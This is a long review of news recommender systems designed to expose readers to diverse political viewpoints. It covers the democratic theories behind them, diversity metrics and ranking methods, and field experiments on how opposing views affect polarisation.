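These theories can't settle an argument about political bias, because people can accuse the theories of bias too. A developer who picks the critical model will probably give more space to immigrants who oppose the bill, while one who picks the liberal model will let the bill's supporters read what they prefer. Those supporters have an obvious reason to favor the liberal model. The theories also come from particular places, and Vrijenhoek acknowledges that the thesis reflects Western European ideas about public media and the role of news, which may not fit the United States or the Global South.

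Anyone who builds a news recommender takes a position on what news is for. A company that ranks stories by predicted clicks has taken one, even if nobody there has read any political theory. Helberger thinks the first wave of recommenders broadly matched the liberal model. If a company names its model, critics at least know what they are disagreeing with.

A country can use more than one model. Helberger suggests that public broadcasters could run deliberative recommenders and campaign groups could run critical ones, since commercial companies are unlikely to build them. People could then choose between recommenders based on different theories, as well as choosing which stories to read.

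But that helps only if people use more than one service. *Challenges for Diversity-Focussed News Recommender Systems* (Bruns, 2026) describes a survey by Pascal Schneiders and Andreas Riedl that asked people about four kinds of recommender. The kinds based on diversity and on popularity got the most support, but people whose news was already narrow were the least interested in the diversity-based kind. Many of them would probably stay with a liberal recommender.

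### Theories written for the press

Helberger draws on theories about newspapers and broadcasters, which employ journalists and often have a public mission. Social media platforms produce little or no news themselves, and their feeds may never end. Vrijenhoek considers recommending news on these platforms different enough to limit the thesis mainly to recommenders built by and for news organisations. Habermas argues that platforms offer no substitute for professional journalists who select and check what people read, and that some users retreat into echo chambers.

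Stolwijk and colleagues reply that a platform can contribute to deliberation without being a good place for it. Society as a whole can deliberate even if no part of it meets every standard. A platform could let people speak rudely if that helps suppressed voices to be heard, while shielding users whom rudeness would drive away. It could then pass new arguments on to journalists and politicians, and bring reliable reporting to people who don't read newspapers. On this account, both the woman's angry article and the calmer report could contribute to deliberation, the first on a platform and the second in the press.

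This is a more realistic standard for platforms, but it may be too easy to meet. The measures that Stolwijk and colleagues propose include likes and comments, which platforms already try to increase. They see this overlap as an advantage because it would make the approach easier for companies to adopt. Evidence from Twitter and X suggests the overlap is also a risk, since ranking by users' reactions can promote hostility that users don't want.

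### A recommender with no duty to democracy

A liberal might argue that a recommender is a service whose duty is to give readers what they want without deceiving them, and that it need not expose them to diverse viewpoints. On this view, if the engineer wants stories that support the bill, a company that provides them without deceiving him has no further obligation to improve the country's politics. Helberger's liberal model requires slightly more, such as warnings about crises, but these can appear outside the recommender.

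The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* argues that large platforms govern public communication, because they make and enforce the rules by which people speak to one another and decide where attention goes. Like governments, platforms can't disclaim responsibility for oppression merely because the people they govern are oppressing each other. Correcting each harm as it appears isn't enough either, because a company that stops ranking by engagement has to rank by something else, and it needs an aim to choose between remedies that conflict.

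The argument is convincing for a platform that millions of people can't easily avoid, but much weaker for a small news app, which doesn't govern its readers because they can switch to another in a minute. A liberal could accept this distinction, since concentrated power over opinion already counts as a threat in the liberal model. The engineer's favourite app could then give him six stories from his own side, but a platform that most of the country relies on for news would have to justify doing the same.

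## How can a recommender be built to show diverse viewpoints?

A developer who has chosen a theory of democracy still needs a way to measure whether a list of recommended articles fits it, and a method for producing lists that do. Rough measures exist. The methods are harder to judge because researchers have tested most of them on simulated readers or old click records.

There are four main approaches. A recommender can ignore an article's slant, record the slant and counter it, reorder a list so that its articles differ more, or fill the list to match a mix that editors have chosen.

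### Five measures

Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed five measures, which they derived from the democratic models.

Calibration measures how much a recommendation list differs from the reader's history in topics and writing complexity, and is zero when they match.

Fragmentation is the distance between the lists of different readers. Software first groups articles about the same event, then compares two lists from the top down:

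fragmentation = 1 − (1 − s) × sum over d of s^(d−1) × A(d)

A(d) is the share of the first d events that the two lists have in common, and s, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the lower places count. When s is 0.5, two long lists score 0.31 if they share only their top story and 0.69 if they differ only in their top story.

Activation compares the strength of emotion in the list and the pool. Software rates each article's tone from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The measure takes the absolute value of each rating, subtracts the pool's average from the list's, and halves the result. Vrijenhoek and colleagues assume that emotional writing makes readers more likely to act, an effect they can't measure directly.

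Representation compares the mix of opinions in the list with a target mix. For the critical model, the target is the inverse of the pool's mix, so the rarest opinions get the largest share.

Alternative voices measures the presence of people from minority groups:

alternative voices = (m ÷ M) ÷ (n ÷ N)

Here m and M are the numbers of times the list and the pool mention people from minorities, and n and N are the same counts for everyone else. If the pool mentions people from minorities 40 times and others 160 times, and the list mentions them 6 and 14 times, the score is 0.15 ÷ 0.0875, or about 1.7. A score above 1 means that minorities make up a larger share of mentions in the list than in the pool. But any mention counts, so an article in which a minister attacks immigrants by name would raise the score.

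The table shows the score that suits each model. A dash means that the model sets no target.

| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, topics | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration, complexity | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | As in society | Equal | Inverted |
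| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

### Scoring a short list

Four of these measures ignore the order of the list, and their scales differ. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, replaced them with one formula that compares any two distributions:

divergence = sum over categories of Q × f(P ÷ Q)

f(t) = ½ × [t × log₂ t + (t + 1) × log₂ (2 ÷ (t + 1))]

Q is a category's share of the list. P is its share of whatever the list is compared with, such as the pool, the reader's history or another reader's list. Articles near the top can count for more in these shares. The score is the square root of the sum and runs from 0, when the two distributions match, to 1, when they have no category in common. The Kullback–Leibler formula in the earlier measure of representation has no upper limit, and its result changes if P and Q swap places.

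Suppose a list has four articles about the immigration bill, two in favour followed by two against, and the target is equal space. A simple way to allow for order is to give the four places weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The articles in favour then have 72 per cent of the total weight and those against have 28 per cent. The sum is 0.72 × f(0.5 ÷ 0.72) + 0.28 × f(0.5 ÷ 0.28), or about 0.037, and the score is its square root, 0.19. Without the weights, the score would be 0. Moving the two articles against the bill to the middle of the list would reduce the weighted score to 0.09.

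To avoid dividing by zero when a view is missing, the method mixes a little of each distribution into the other. A list of four articles in favour would then score 0.56, which is bad for a deliberative recommender, but a high score can be good under another model. Vrijenhoek and colleagues offer the scores so that developers can check a system against its own aims, and they set no thresholds.

Researchers also use the same name for different measurements. *D-RDW* measures representation by comparing how often articles mention each political party, while *Democratizing News Recommenders* compares how articles frame their stories. *Democratizing News Recommenders* also defines alternative voices by how far the frames differ from those in the reader's history, with no reference to minorities, so a recommender could score well even if none of the articles it recommends quote an immigrant. Scores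 for "representation" or "alternative voices" therefore can't be compared across papers.

### Hiding the slant

The first approach aims to keep a recommender from learning a reader's politics. Shivaram and colleagues, whose simulations showed how a slant learned on one topic spreads to others, built a network to do this. It focuses on words that identify a topic and gives little weight to partisan words that appear across many topics. For example, "visa" might help match an article about the immigration bill to a reader, while "socialist" would have little effect.

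Adversarial training works on the whole text instead of individual words. One network turns an article into a list of numbers, and a second uses those numbers to predict whether the article leans left or right. Developers adjust the first network until the second can no longer predict the slant. If this works, the numbers still describe the article's subject but not its slant, so the recommender matches readers to articles by subject alone.

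The resulting lists can still be one-sided. Earl and colleagues point out that left-leaning or right-leaning outlets often dominate the coverage of a topic. If 80 of the 100 articles about border security come from the right, a recommender whose developers removed the information needed to detect slant will pick about eight right-leaning articles out of ten without detecting the imbalance.

Slant can also lie in the facts an article includes. One outlet may report mainly on crimes by immigrants and another on families waiting for visas, both in neutral language. A recommender could treat these as separate subjects and keep recommending the first to a reader, even after its developers have removed every partisan word.

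Hiding articles' political slant from a recommender makes sense if the goal is to keep the ranking from adding slant of its own, but a recommender meant to show readers both sides has to be able to tell them apart.

### Recommending from a reader's opponents

Earl and colleagues therefore keep the information about slant and use it to find articles that challenge the reader. Their method has three steps.

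The first step separates slanted from slant-free content. Software based on BERT, a language model from Google, turns each article's headline and description into 256 numbers. A network then produces two lists of 128 numbers from these, one for the slanted content and one for the rest. It learns by minimising

loss = −log C(slanted half) − 1 ÷ log C(slant-free half) + ½ × (reconstruction error)²

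C is the probability that a classifier, given only that half, assigns to the article's correct label (left, centre or right). The first term is small if the slanted half reveals the label. The second is large if the slant-free half reveals it. This second term is about 9.5 when C is 0.9, and 0.9 when C is one in three, as it would be from guessing. The third ensures that the two halves together still describe the original article.

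Earl and colleagues train the classifier itself to fail on the half meant to be slant-free, so its failure is weak evidence that no slant remains there. This weakness hardly affects their recommender, which uses only the slanted half.

The second step estimates each reader's political position. A reader's profile is the average of the slanted halves of the articles they have read, with more weight on the articles they were most likely to click. The researchers built similar profiles for a typical member of each of Pew's nine political types. A reader's position is the set of nine distances between their profile and these typical profiles.

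With three types instead of nine, a reader might be at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a typical liberal, centrist and conservative. A second reader, at distances of 3, 2 and 1, has a correlation of −1 with the first. A third, at 2, 3 and 4, is further from all three types than the first reader but has the same pattern of distances, so their correlation is +1.

In the third step, the system finds the eight readers whose patterns correlate most negatively with the reader's own. It then looks at what these opponents liked, what the readers most similar to them liked, and so on:

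predicted ratings = h₁F × (h₂N + h₃N² + h₄N³ + h₅N⁴) × known ratings

F is a table that links each reader to their opponents, and N links each reader to the most similar ones. The system learns the weights h for each reader and recommends the ten unread articles with the highest predicted ratings. The ratings come from people with different politics, so these are articles that the other side liked.

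### What happened to 1,000 simulated readers

Earl and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated readers, divided among Pew's types in the same proportions as the American public. Each reader had clicked on 20 articles from a pool of 4,000, and the system used ten of these clicks to build that reader's profile. The table compares the method with a standard one that recommends what similar readers liked. Each pair of figures gives the result for the standard method first, then the result for recommendations from opponents. Slant runs from −2 to +2, and the last row shows its average absolute value.

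| Readers | Click-through | Normalised entropy | Average slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid liberals | 0.74 → 0.40 | 0.36 → 0.71 | −1.56 → +0.05 |
| Core conservatives | 0.77 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.68 | +1.39 → −0.38 |
| Devout and diverse | 0.42 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.70 | +0.45 → −0.28 |
| Bystanders | 0.41 → 0.37 | 0.74 → 0.66 | −0.90 → −0.30 |
| All nine types | 0.64 → 0.41 | 0.50 → 0.70 | 1.20 → 0.30 |

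On average, the lists became more varied and much less slanted, and readers clicked on about a third fewer articles. The strongest partisans accounted for much of the change. Bystanders, who take little interest in politics, already had varied lists, and the new method made theirs slightly less varied.

Earl and colleagues also measured how far each list was from the reader's history on the same topic. This distance is the average amount that the articles' slant scores would have to change for the two to match. For example, if a reader's history on taxes is all at −1 and the new articles are half at 0 and half at +1, the distance is 1.5. They aimed for a distance between 1.5 and 2, which they think includes the other side without showing only its most extreme articles. Their method averaged 1.64, compared with 1.00 for the standard method.

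A simpler version picked opponents by comparing readers' ratings of individual articles, without the political map. Its average slant was even closer to zero, at 0.17, so it would have looked better in an audit that measured only average slant. But it reached that average by recommending more extreme articles. Core conservatives had read 31 articles about technology, with an average slant of +0.33. The simpler version recommended 107 more, all scored −2. The full method recommended 46, which averaged −0.91 and covered a wider range.

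The drop in clicks was deliberate, because Earl and colleagues designed the method to find articles that readers are less likely to choose, not to minimize lost clicks. The simulated readers also can't get used to the new articles, be won over by a good headline or close the app in annoyance, so 0.41 is a poor guide to what a company would lose.

A more serious limitation is that Earl and colleagues used a balanced pool, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when most articles favour one side. If 60 articles favoured side A and 10 favoured side B, the system would have only those 10 opposing articles to show readers on side A, and it would probably keep recommending the same few.

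Each article also takes its slant score from its outlet, so articles with different scores may not present opposing views. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated reader who had read two articles about the military, scored 0 and +1, was recommended two scored −1. One reported a pause in talks with the Taliban after an attack on Bagram air base, and the other was about American companies and Iraqi oil. Both came from outlets further to the left, but judging by their headlines, neither seems to respond to anything in the earlier articles.

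Earl and colleagues note that a company could also use the political map for the opposite purpose, to find each reader's closest allies and maximise clicks. They consider this unethical.

### Reordering by framing

Other researchers leave the recommender alone and reorder the list it produces. The usual method fills the new list one place at a time with the article that has the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest article already chosen

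Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first article has been chosen. One candidate for second place has a relevance of 0.8 but a similarity of 0.9 to the first article, so it scores −0.05. Another has a relevance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2, so it scores 0.15 and is ranked second.

The result depends on what counts as similar. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (Mulder, Inel and colleagues, 2021) compares articles by how they frame an issue. It uses political communication scholar Robert Entman's definition, in which a frame consists of a definition of the problem, its causes, a moral judgment of those causes and a recommended remedy.

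The software looks for the problem in an opinion piece's headline and opening paragraphs, for causes and judgments in the middle, and for suggestions at the end, because three experts on framing said that opinion pieces tend to follow this order. It classifies the subject of each part, measures the tone of the middle paragraphs, and combines the differences between two articles into one score. It does not identify which side an article is on, and it probably wouldn't work on ordinary news reports, which have a different structure.

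In a test on 214 Dutch opinion pieces, ranking entirely by diversity instead of relevance raised the diversity score from 0.55 to 0.79 and cut relevance from 0.58 to 0.27. Mulder and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise may be circular, because the same software identifies topics for both the reordering and the diversity score.

They then ran a two-week trial with 2,076 active users of Blendle, a Dutch news aggregator. Below each of 24 articles, most of them about the coronavirus, one group saw the three most relevant opinion pieces and the other saw the three most diverse. Among readers who finished the original article, each set of three received an average of 0.31 clicks in the first group and 0.25 in the second. Both groups were about equally likely to finish the pieces they opened and to mark them as favourites.

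This is encouraging because the second group's lists gave no weight to relevance, and lists that gave it some weight would presumably have lost fewer clicks. But Mulder and colleagues chose people who often clicked on recommendations, and they didn't ask whether readers noticed a wider range of views.

In the tests without live readers, putting more weight on diversity also made the most frequently recommended article appear two to four times as often, and some publishers dropped out of the recommendations. An article unlike all the others adds diversity to almost any list, so the system recommends it to almost everyone. This makes different readers' lists more alike, even though each list is more varied. Mulder and colleagues warn that the favoured article may be an extreme one.

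### Fifteen frames

Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, use a list of 15 general frames, such as "economic", "morality" and "crime and punishment". A language model assigns each article its main frame, and the recommender ranks articles by

score = match with the reader's interests + λ × similarity to the frames the reader has seen

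Here λ has a different role. A positive value gives readers more of the frames they know, and a negative one gives them unfamiliar frames. The researchers tested values from −1 to +1 on click records from a Brazilian news portal and from Ekstra Bladet, a Danish tabloid. They measured accuracy by how often the system ranked an article the reader had clicked above one they had passed over, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

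On the Brazilian data, lowering λ from 0 to −1 increased the divergence between the frames in readers' lists and those in their history from 0.69 to 0.78 (on a scale of 0 to 1), but cut accuracy from 78 to 67 per cent. Lowering λ to −0.4 achieved about 70 per cent of the increase in divergence with about a quarter of the loss in accuracy, so a moderate setting looks like a much better trade-off than an extreme one.

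The Danish results are less orderly. Accuracy fell from 61 to 56 per cent at −1, but the distance from readers' past frames was greatest at −0.4. The frames in the lists were furthest from those in the whole pool at +1, the setting meant to give readers familiar frames. Danish readers had already seen nearly 12 of the 15 frames on average, compared with about four for the Brazilians, so the system had few new frames to show them.

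The software's identification of frames is also doubtful. It was right for 67 per cent of American test articles and 53 per cent of Portuguese-language ones, and it did particularly badly on morality, fairness and quality of life in the Portuguese-language test. Yet it put half of the Danish articles under morality or fairness, and more than a quarter of the Brazilian ones under quality of life. Dattawad and colleagues say that such errors could distort their results.

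Even a perfect frame classifier would not reliably distinguish viewpoints. An article that says immigrants take jobs and one that says they fill labor shortages both have an economic frame, so the system would treat them as similar. It would treat two articles against an immigration bill as diverse if one objected on legal grounds and the other on moral grounds.

### Filling a chosen mix

Developers can also start by deciding what the recommended list should contain. *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (2023) turned the deliberative model into a working recommender and tested it on readers. Developers can turn the model's requirement of equal space into a target, such as the same number of articles about each political party.

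Parties are easier for software to recognise than opinions, but they are an imperfect substitute. If four of five parties support the immigration bill and each party gets two of the ten places, the list could contain eight articles in favour and two against.

The algorithm in *D-RDW* lets its operator choose the target. It takes a random walk through the click records, from a reader to an article they read, then to someone else who read it, then to another article that person read. The articles it finds this way have some connection to the reader's interests, and the algorithm picks a list from them that fits the target. In tests on the Danish data, it was among the methods whose mix of party mentions differed most from the pool's. So were several standard recommenders with a reordering step, so the random walk may not be necessary to produce this difference.

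A deliberative recommender must meet several targets at once, such as equal space, calm language and well-supported arguments. Stolwijk and colleagues find problems with the two obvious ways of combining them. If developers add the scores together, a high score for politeness can offset leaving out one side. If they set a minimum for each score, a list that fails on politeness is rejected however many views it includes. Stolwijk and colleagues suggest giving the targets different weights for different people and spreading them over time, so that a reader might get a background article today and an opposing argument later.

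### The data behind the tests

Most of these methods have been tested on a few public datasets built for predicting clicks. The tests in *RADio* used MIND, a large collection of clicks on Microsoft News. Dattawad and colleagues chose other data because they wanted more hard news, such as politics and economics, which they consider better for studying diversity. They cite Vrijenhoek's critique of MIND, *Do you MIND?* (2023).

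The replacement datasets also have problems. About a third of the Danish articles are in the sport and entertainment sections, and only 0.3 per cent are in the opinion section. Most of the Brazilian dataset's categories are abbreviations for states, so a list with "diverse categories" may just contain news from more parts of Brazil.

Click records also can't show how readers would respond to articles they were never offered. A trial on a live service can.

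### What diversity costs in clicks

The largest recent live trial suggests that some kinds of diversity don't reduce clicks. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) reports the trial, in which the Dutch news site NU.nl randomly divided its users among four versions of its recommender for two weeks in January 2025.

One version left the lists unchanged. Another took articles from each section of the site in turn, such as sport, economy and culture. The other two started with twice as many articles as they needed and repeatedly removed the one most similar to the rest. One of these measured similarity by the words that articles shared, and the other by a language model's representation of their meaning.

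The version that used the language model raised the click-through rate from 11.61 to 11.91 per cent. The version that took sections in turn lowered it to 10.74 per cent, perhaps because it showed sport to people who don't like it. The version that compared words made almost no difference.

In a small survey that March, readers rated the language model's lists as more relevant than the undiversified ones (3.69 against 3.38 out of 5) but no more varied. The survey is weaker evidence than the clicks because only about 1.5 per cent of the people who saw it answered, and the two kinds of list were shown in different weeks.

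In the trial, which wasn't about politics, the language model's version mostly gave readers fewer articles about football and more about other subjects. The table lists this trial alongside the tests that dealt more directly with viewpoints.

| Test | What became more diverse | Clicks before | Clicks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NU.nl, by meaning | Subjects | 11.61% | 11.91% | +3% |
| NU.nl, by section | Sections of the site | 11.61% | 10.74% | −7% |
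| Blendle | Framing of opinion pieces | 0.31 per set | 0.25 per set | −19% |
| Simulated Americans | Slant of outlets | 0.64 per article | 0.41 per article | −36% |

The loss grows as the diversity becomes more political, as one would expect if readers like variety but prefer their own side. But the tests differ in too many other ways to prove this. The two with the largest losses also used the most aggressive settings, and the last test had no real readers. A news company would most want to see a large live trial that balances political viewpoints at a moderate setting, but nobody seems to have published one.

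### Views that nobody published

All of these methods choose from existing articles, often from fewer than it seems. On NU.nl, only articles from the previous 24 hours were eligible, which left 150 to 300 across all subjects. For a list of five, the versions that removed similar articles considered only the ten that best matched the reader's interests. If all ten took the same side on a tax bill, reordering them could not have added an article from the other side. *Democratizing News Recommenders* tries to solve this by including multiple perspectives earlier, when the system picks candidate articles.

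A recommender can't show a view that is missing from the whole pool of articles. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender can't make up for a pool of poor quality or little diversity, and that their measures don't account for bias in the pool. Suppose every available article supports the immigration bill. If the target is the mix in the pool, any list gets a perfect representation score of 0. If the target is equal space for supporters and opponents, every list scores 0.56. The second target at least reveals the problem, but the recommender can't improve the score.

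Having one opposing article is only slightly better, because every reader who needs the other side's case gets the same article. If it is badly argued, they may conclude that the other side has no good arguments.

An operator can enlarge the pool of articles by accepting older ones or adding other publishers. Older articles may be out of date, and more publishers won't help if they all ignore the same view. Software can also rewrite existing articles. Earl and colleagues mention a network that replaces partisan language with neutral language, but changing "death tax" to "estate tax" doesn't add an argument or a fact that the reporter left out. If nobody has written an article arguing against a bill, an editor has to commission one.

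## What does exposure to opposing views do to readers?

Most arguments for diverse recommendation lists include the prediction that reading opposing views will change readers. A supporter of an immigration bill who reads the case against it is supposed to understand the issue better, become more tolerant of the bill's opponents, or at least dislike them less. Dattawad and colleagues, who built a recommender that varies the framing of the stories it recommends, expect diversity to encourage democratic participation but concede that the evidence is limited.

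The prediction covers four outcomes, any of which can change without the others: readers' knowledge of an issue, their policy opinions, their tolerance (willingness to accept that other people hold different views) and their affective polarisation (dislike of people on the other side). For example, the engineer might learn how many families the bill would separate, still support it, and think worse of the people who campaign against it.

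Researchers often report changes in standard deviations to compare results measured on different scales. An increase of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Many effects in this field are that small or smaller.

### Experiments with news recommenders

For *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022) built a news app for German-speaking Switzerland. It drew on outlets from the left-wing weekly WOZ to the right-wing Weltwoche, and hid which outlet each article came from. Over five weeks, one group saw the newest articles first, another saw articles that matched their politics, and a third saw a mix from across the political spectrum. The final sample had 151 people, only 28 of them in the third group.

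Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views". People given the mixed list agreed more than those given the newest articles, especially if they were conservative. The regression coefficients suggest a sharper divide, with a difference of +1.4 points for the most conservative reader possible, +0.2 for one in the middle and −1.1 for the most liberal. With 28 participants, the estimates for the two extremes are too uncertain to take literally, but the result doesn't look like a general gain in tolerance.

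The experiment has two other weaknesses. Heitz and colleagues didn't measure tolerance beforehand, and they excluded 114 of their 265 recruits for using the app too little. The mixed list made no difference to political participation or to how people rated their own political knowledge and interest. Participants didn't notice the diversity either, as all three groups gave the app similar ratings for covering multiple political opinions.

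*It ain't easy* (2025) reports a Dutch experiment with 715 people that varied how often a news feed featured minorities and how emotional its language was, two features most important to a critical recommender. A single session had "at best very small effects" on tolerance, political participation and support for policies. The most extreme forms of diversity may also have made readers less satisfied.

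Ludwig, Grote and colleagues (2023), in *Divided by the Algorithm*, tested whether more of the same news polarises people. They asked 750 Germans to choose one of six articles about refugees and migration, read it, and then choose from further sets of six. One recommender picked articles similar to those the reader had already chosen. Two others did the same, but one favoured negative language and the other balanced language. On average, none of the three changed readers' opinions or their feelings about political parties, compared with random articles.

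Among people who read for longer, the negative recommender was associated with more affective polarisation and the balanced one with less extreme opinions. But people chose how long to read, so reading time may reflect something else, such as interest in the topic. These were also the only two significant results among 12 such comparisons.

*Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (Ludwig, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger pair of experiments, in which the recommenders took account of readers' politics. The participants, 1,786 in Germany and 1,306 in the United States, each read five articles about migration. One recommender chose articles that people with similar politics to the reader had rated highly. A "balanced" one chose half of its articles this way and took the other half from people with other politics. A third group of readers saw random articles.

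The same-side recommender made the opinions of people at the political centre more extreme, by about 0.2 standard deviations in both countries. This effect disappeared among people whose politics were already extreme, and the recommender had no measurable effect on affective polarisation. The balanced recommender didn't change opinions. In Germany it reduced affective polarisation among people at the centre by about 5.5 points on a 100-point scale, but the estimate for people at the extremes was an increase of about 2 points. In the United States it had no significant effect.

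The German result comes from a comparison with random articles, which were already varied, so it may not reflect a benefit of seeing the other side. Left-wing Germans with the balanced recommender read an average of 2.8 articles that their own group had rated highly, the same as those with the same-side recommender, while those with random articles read 1.2. Perhaps articles that other readers have rated highly, whatever their slant, are less likely to make people angry.

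### Following the other side on Twitter

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018) is the best-known evidence against diverse exposure. Bail, Argyle and colleagues studied Americans who identified with a party and visited Twitter at least three times a week. In October 2017 they offered some of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. Participants didn't know what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side.

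Participants gave their views on ten policy statements before and after the experiment, and the researchers combined the answers into a score on a seven-point scale. Republicans who were offered the liberal account became 0.12 points (about 0.11 standard deviations) more conservative than Republicans in the comparison group. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance. When an opposing argument strengthens the view it challenges, psychologists call this a backlash, backfire or boomerang effect.

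The 0.12 figure includes Republicans who turned the offer down. Only 57 per cent accepted, and if they account for the whole effect, they moved by about 0.2 points on average. Bail and colleagues put the effect at 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who answered every quiz question about the tweets correctly. That estimate is probably too high, because it rests on the assumption that only these most attentive people changed.

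The researchers couldn't establish what caused the backlash. The Republicans may have reacted to the opposing arguments, to seeing more political content of any kind, or to the prominent people making the arguments, who tend to be more partisan than ordinary voters. The experiment measured policy opinions, so it doesn't show whether the Republicans came to dislike Democrats more.

### Reading and watching the other side's news

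In early 2018, the economist Ro'ee Levy randomly offered American Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets, whose posts could then appear in their feeds. According to Levy's (2024) presentation of *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, 48 per cent accepted the offer. About two months later, 17,130 people completed a follow-up survey.

Levy (2021) found that people offered news outlets from the other side came to dislike the opposing party less than people offered outlets from their own side, but by only about 0.03 standard deviations. Levy found no evidence that the outlets changed political opinions. The offers did change which news sites people visited, but Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets, even when they had subscribed to them.

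The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried a much stronger treatment in 2020. They started with about 800 regular Fox News viewers, 92 per cent of them Republican, and assigned more than 300 to watch CNN instead, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). They paid participants $15 an hour for up to seven hours a week. Participants also took paid quizzes to check that they were watching, according to News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022).

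After a month, the switchers knew more about the candidates' positions and had different beliefs about current events. For example, they were about five percentage points more likely to believe that people suffer from long Covid. They were also about seven points more likely to support voting by mail, and they rated Donald Trump and other Republican politicians lower. Their party identity and their attitudes to race, climate change and policing didn't change, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Most of the effects faded over the next two months as people went back to Fox.

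Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, describes the researchers' explanation, partisan coverage filtering, in which a network reports information that helps its side and leaves out information that doesn't. If this is right, the Fox viewers changed their views partly because CNN reported things they hadn't heard. That is a reason to judge a recommendation list by the facts it contains as well as the opinions.

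Even much more partisan news doesn't usually produce a backlash. In another American experiment, researchers paid liberals to read political articles on Breitbart and two other strongly conservative sites, and conservatives to read strongly left-wing ones. They combined surveys with records of what participants read online, and found little sign that either group hardened its opinions or came to dislike the other side more.

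### Changing the feed

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) changed what people saw without asking them to follow or read anything. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the presidential election, they moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of some of the study's 23,377 American participants. Like-minded sources supplied 36 per cent of what these participants saw, compared with 54 per cent for the others.

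The researchers found no measurable effect on eight main outcomes, which included affective polarisation, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims. They could confidently rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations in either direction. None of 272 comparisons among subgroups, such as liberals and conservatives, was significant either. The effect Levy found is well within the 0.12 limit, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

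Replacing like-minded posts in the treated group's feeds raised the share of posts from opposing sources only from 21 to 28 per cent, and the share from sources on neither side rose more. Treated users were more likely than users in the comparison group to react to the like-minded posts they did see.

Another team turned off the ranking algorithm for consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the same election and found no effect on opinions or affective polarisation. Ludwig and colleagues argue that this doesn't settle whether filter bubbles polarise people. Without the algorithm, feeds contained more varied news but also more news from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of these two changes may have cancelled out.

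More recent experiments have found some effects. In one published in *Science* in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues gave 1,256 users of X a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved them up for some users and down for others. Seeing fewer of these posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by about two points. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

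The seven-week experiment on X in 2023 changed some opinions as well as the accounts that people followed. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved to the right on several issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed affective polarisation.

Neither experiment tested a balanced list. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) also addresses a different question, which is how rewarding engagement affects which content rises to the top. It tested this with human participants and rankings that updated as they responded.

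### Why the results differ

The table compares the main field experiments. A dash means that the outcome was not among the main results.

| Experiment | What changed | Length | Policy opinions | Feelings about parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 24 opposing tweets a day | One month | Republicans more conservative | – |
| Levy | Offer of opposing news outlets | Two months | No effect found | Slightly less dislike of the other party |
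| Fox News viewers | CNN in place of Fox | One month | Some changed | Lower ratings of Republicans |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer like-minded posts | Three months | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More or fewer hostile posts | Ten days | – | Two points colder or warmer |

The kind of content seems to matter. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter and Facebook results, noting that Levy used news outlets rather than opinion leaders. Politicians' tweets are often attacks, while a news report may not mention the reader's side at all. The experiment with hostile posts on X fits this explanation. So do Peterson and Kagalwala's three survey experiments in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, where people became less hostile to the other side's news outlets after seeing non-political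 or neutral stories from them. But hostility to an outlet is different from hostility to a party, and no experiment here compares tweets with news reports while keeping everything else the same.

The outcomes also differ. Levy's result, often contrasted with the Twitter backlash, concerns feelings toward the opposing party, whereas the backlash was in policy views. Levy found no change in policy views, so on that outcome the contrast is between a small backlash and no effect.

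Whether opposing views replace a reader's usual news or add to it also matters. The Fox viewers watched CNN during hours when they would otherwise have watched Fox, so they heard less from their own side as well as more from the other. The Twitter users saw opposing tweets in addition to their usual feed. A news recommender that shows ten articles must drop one to add an opposing article, but readers can still get their usual news outside the app.

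Choice probably explains some of the differences too. The Twitter users agreed to follow an account without knowing its politics, while Levy's participants knew which outlets they were subscribing to. The Fox viewers also knew what they were agreeing to, but few would have watched several hours of CNN a week without being paid. Paid experiments can show what happens when people read or watch the other side's news, but not whether a recommender would get them to do so.

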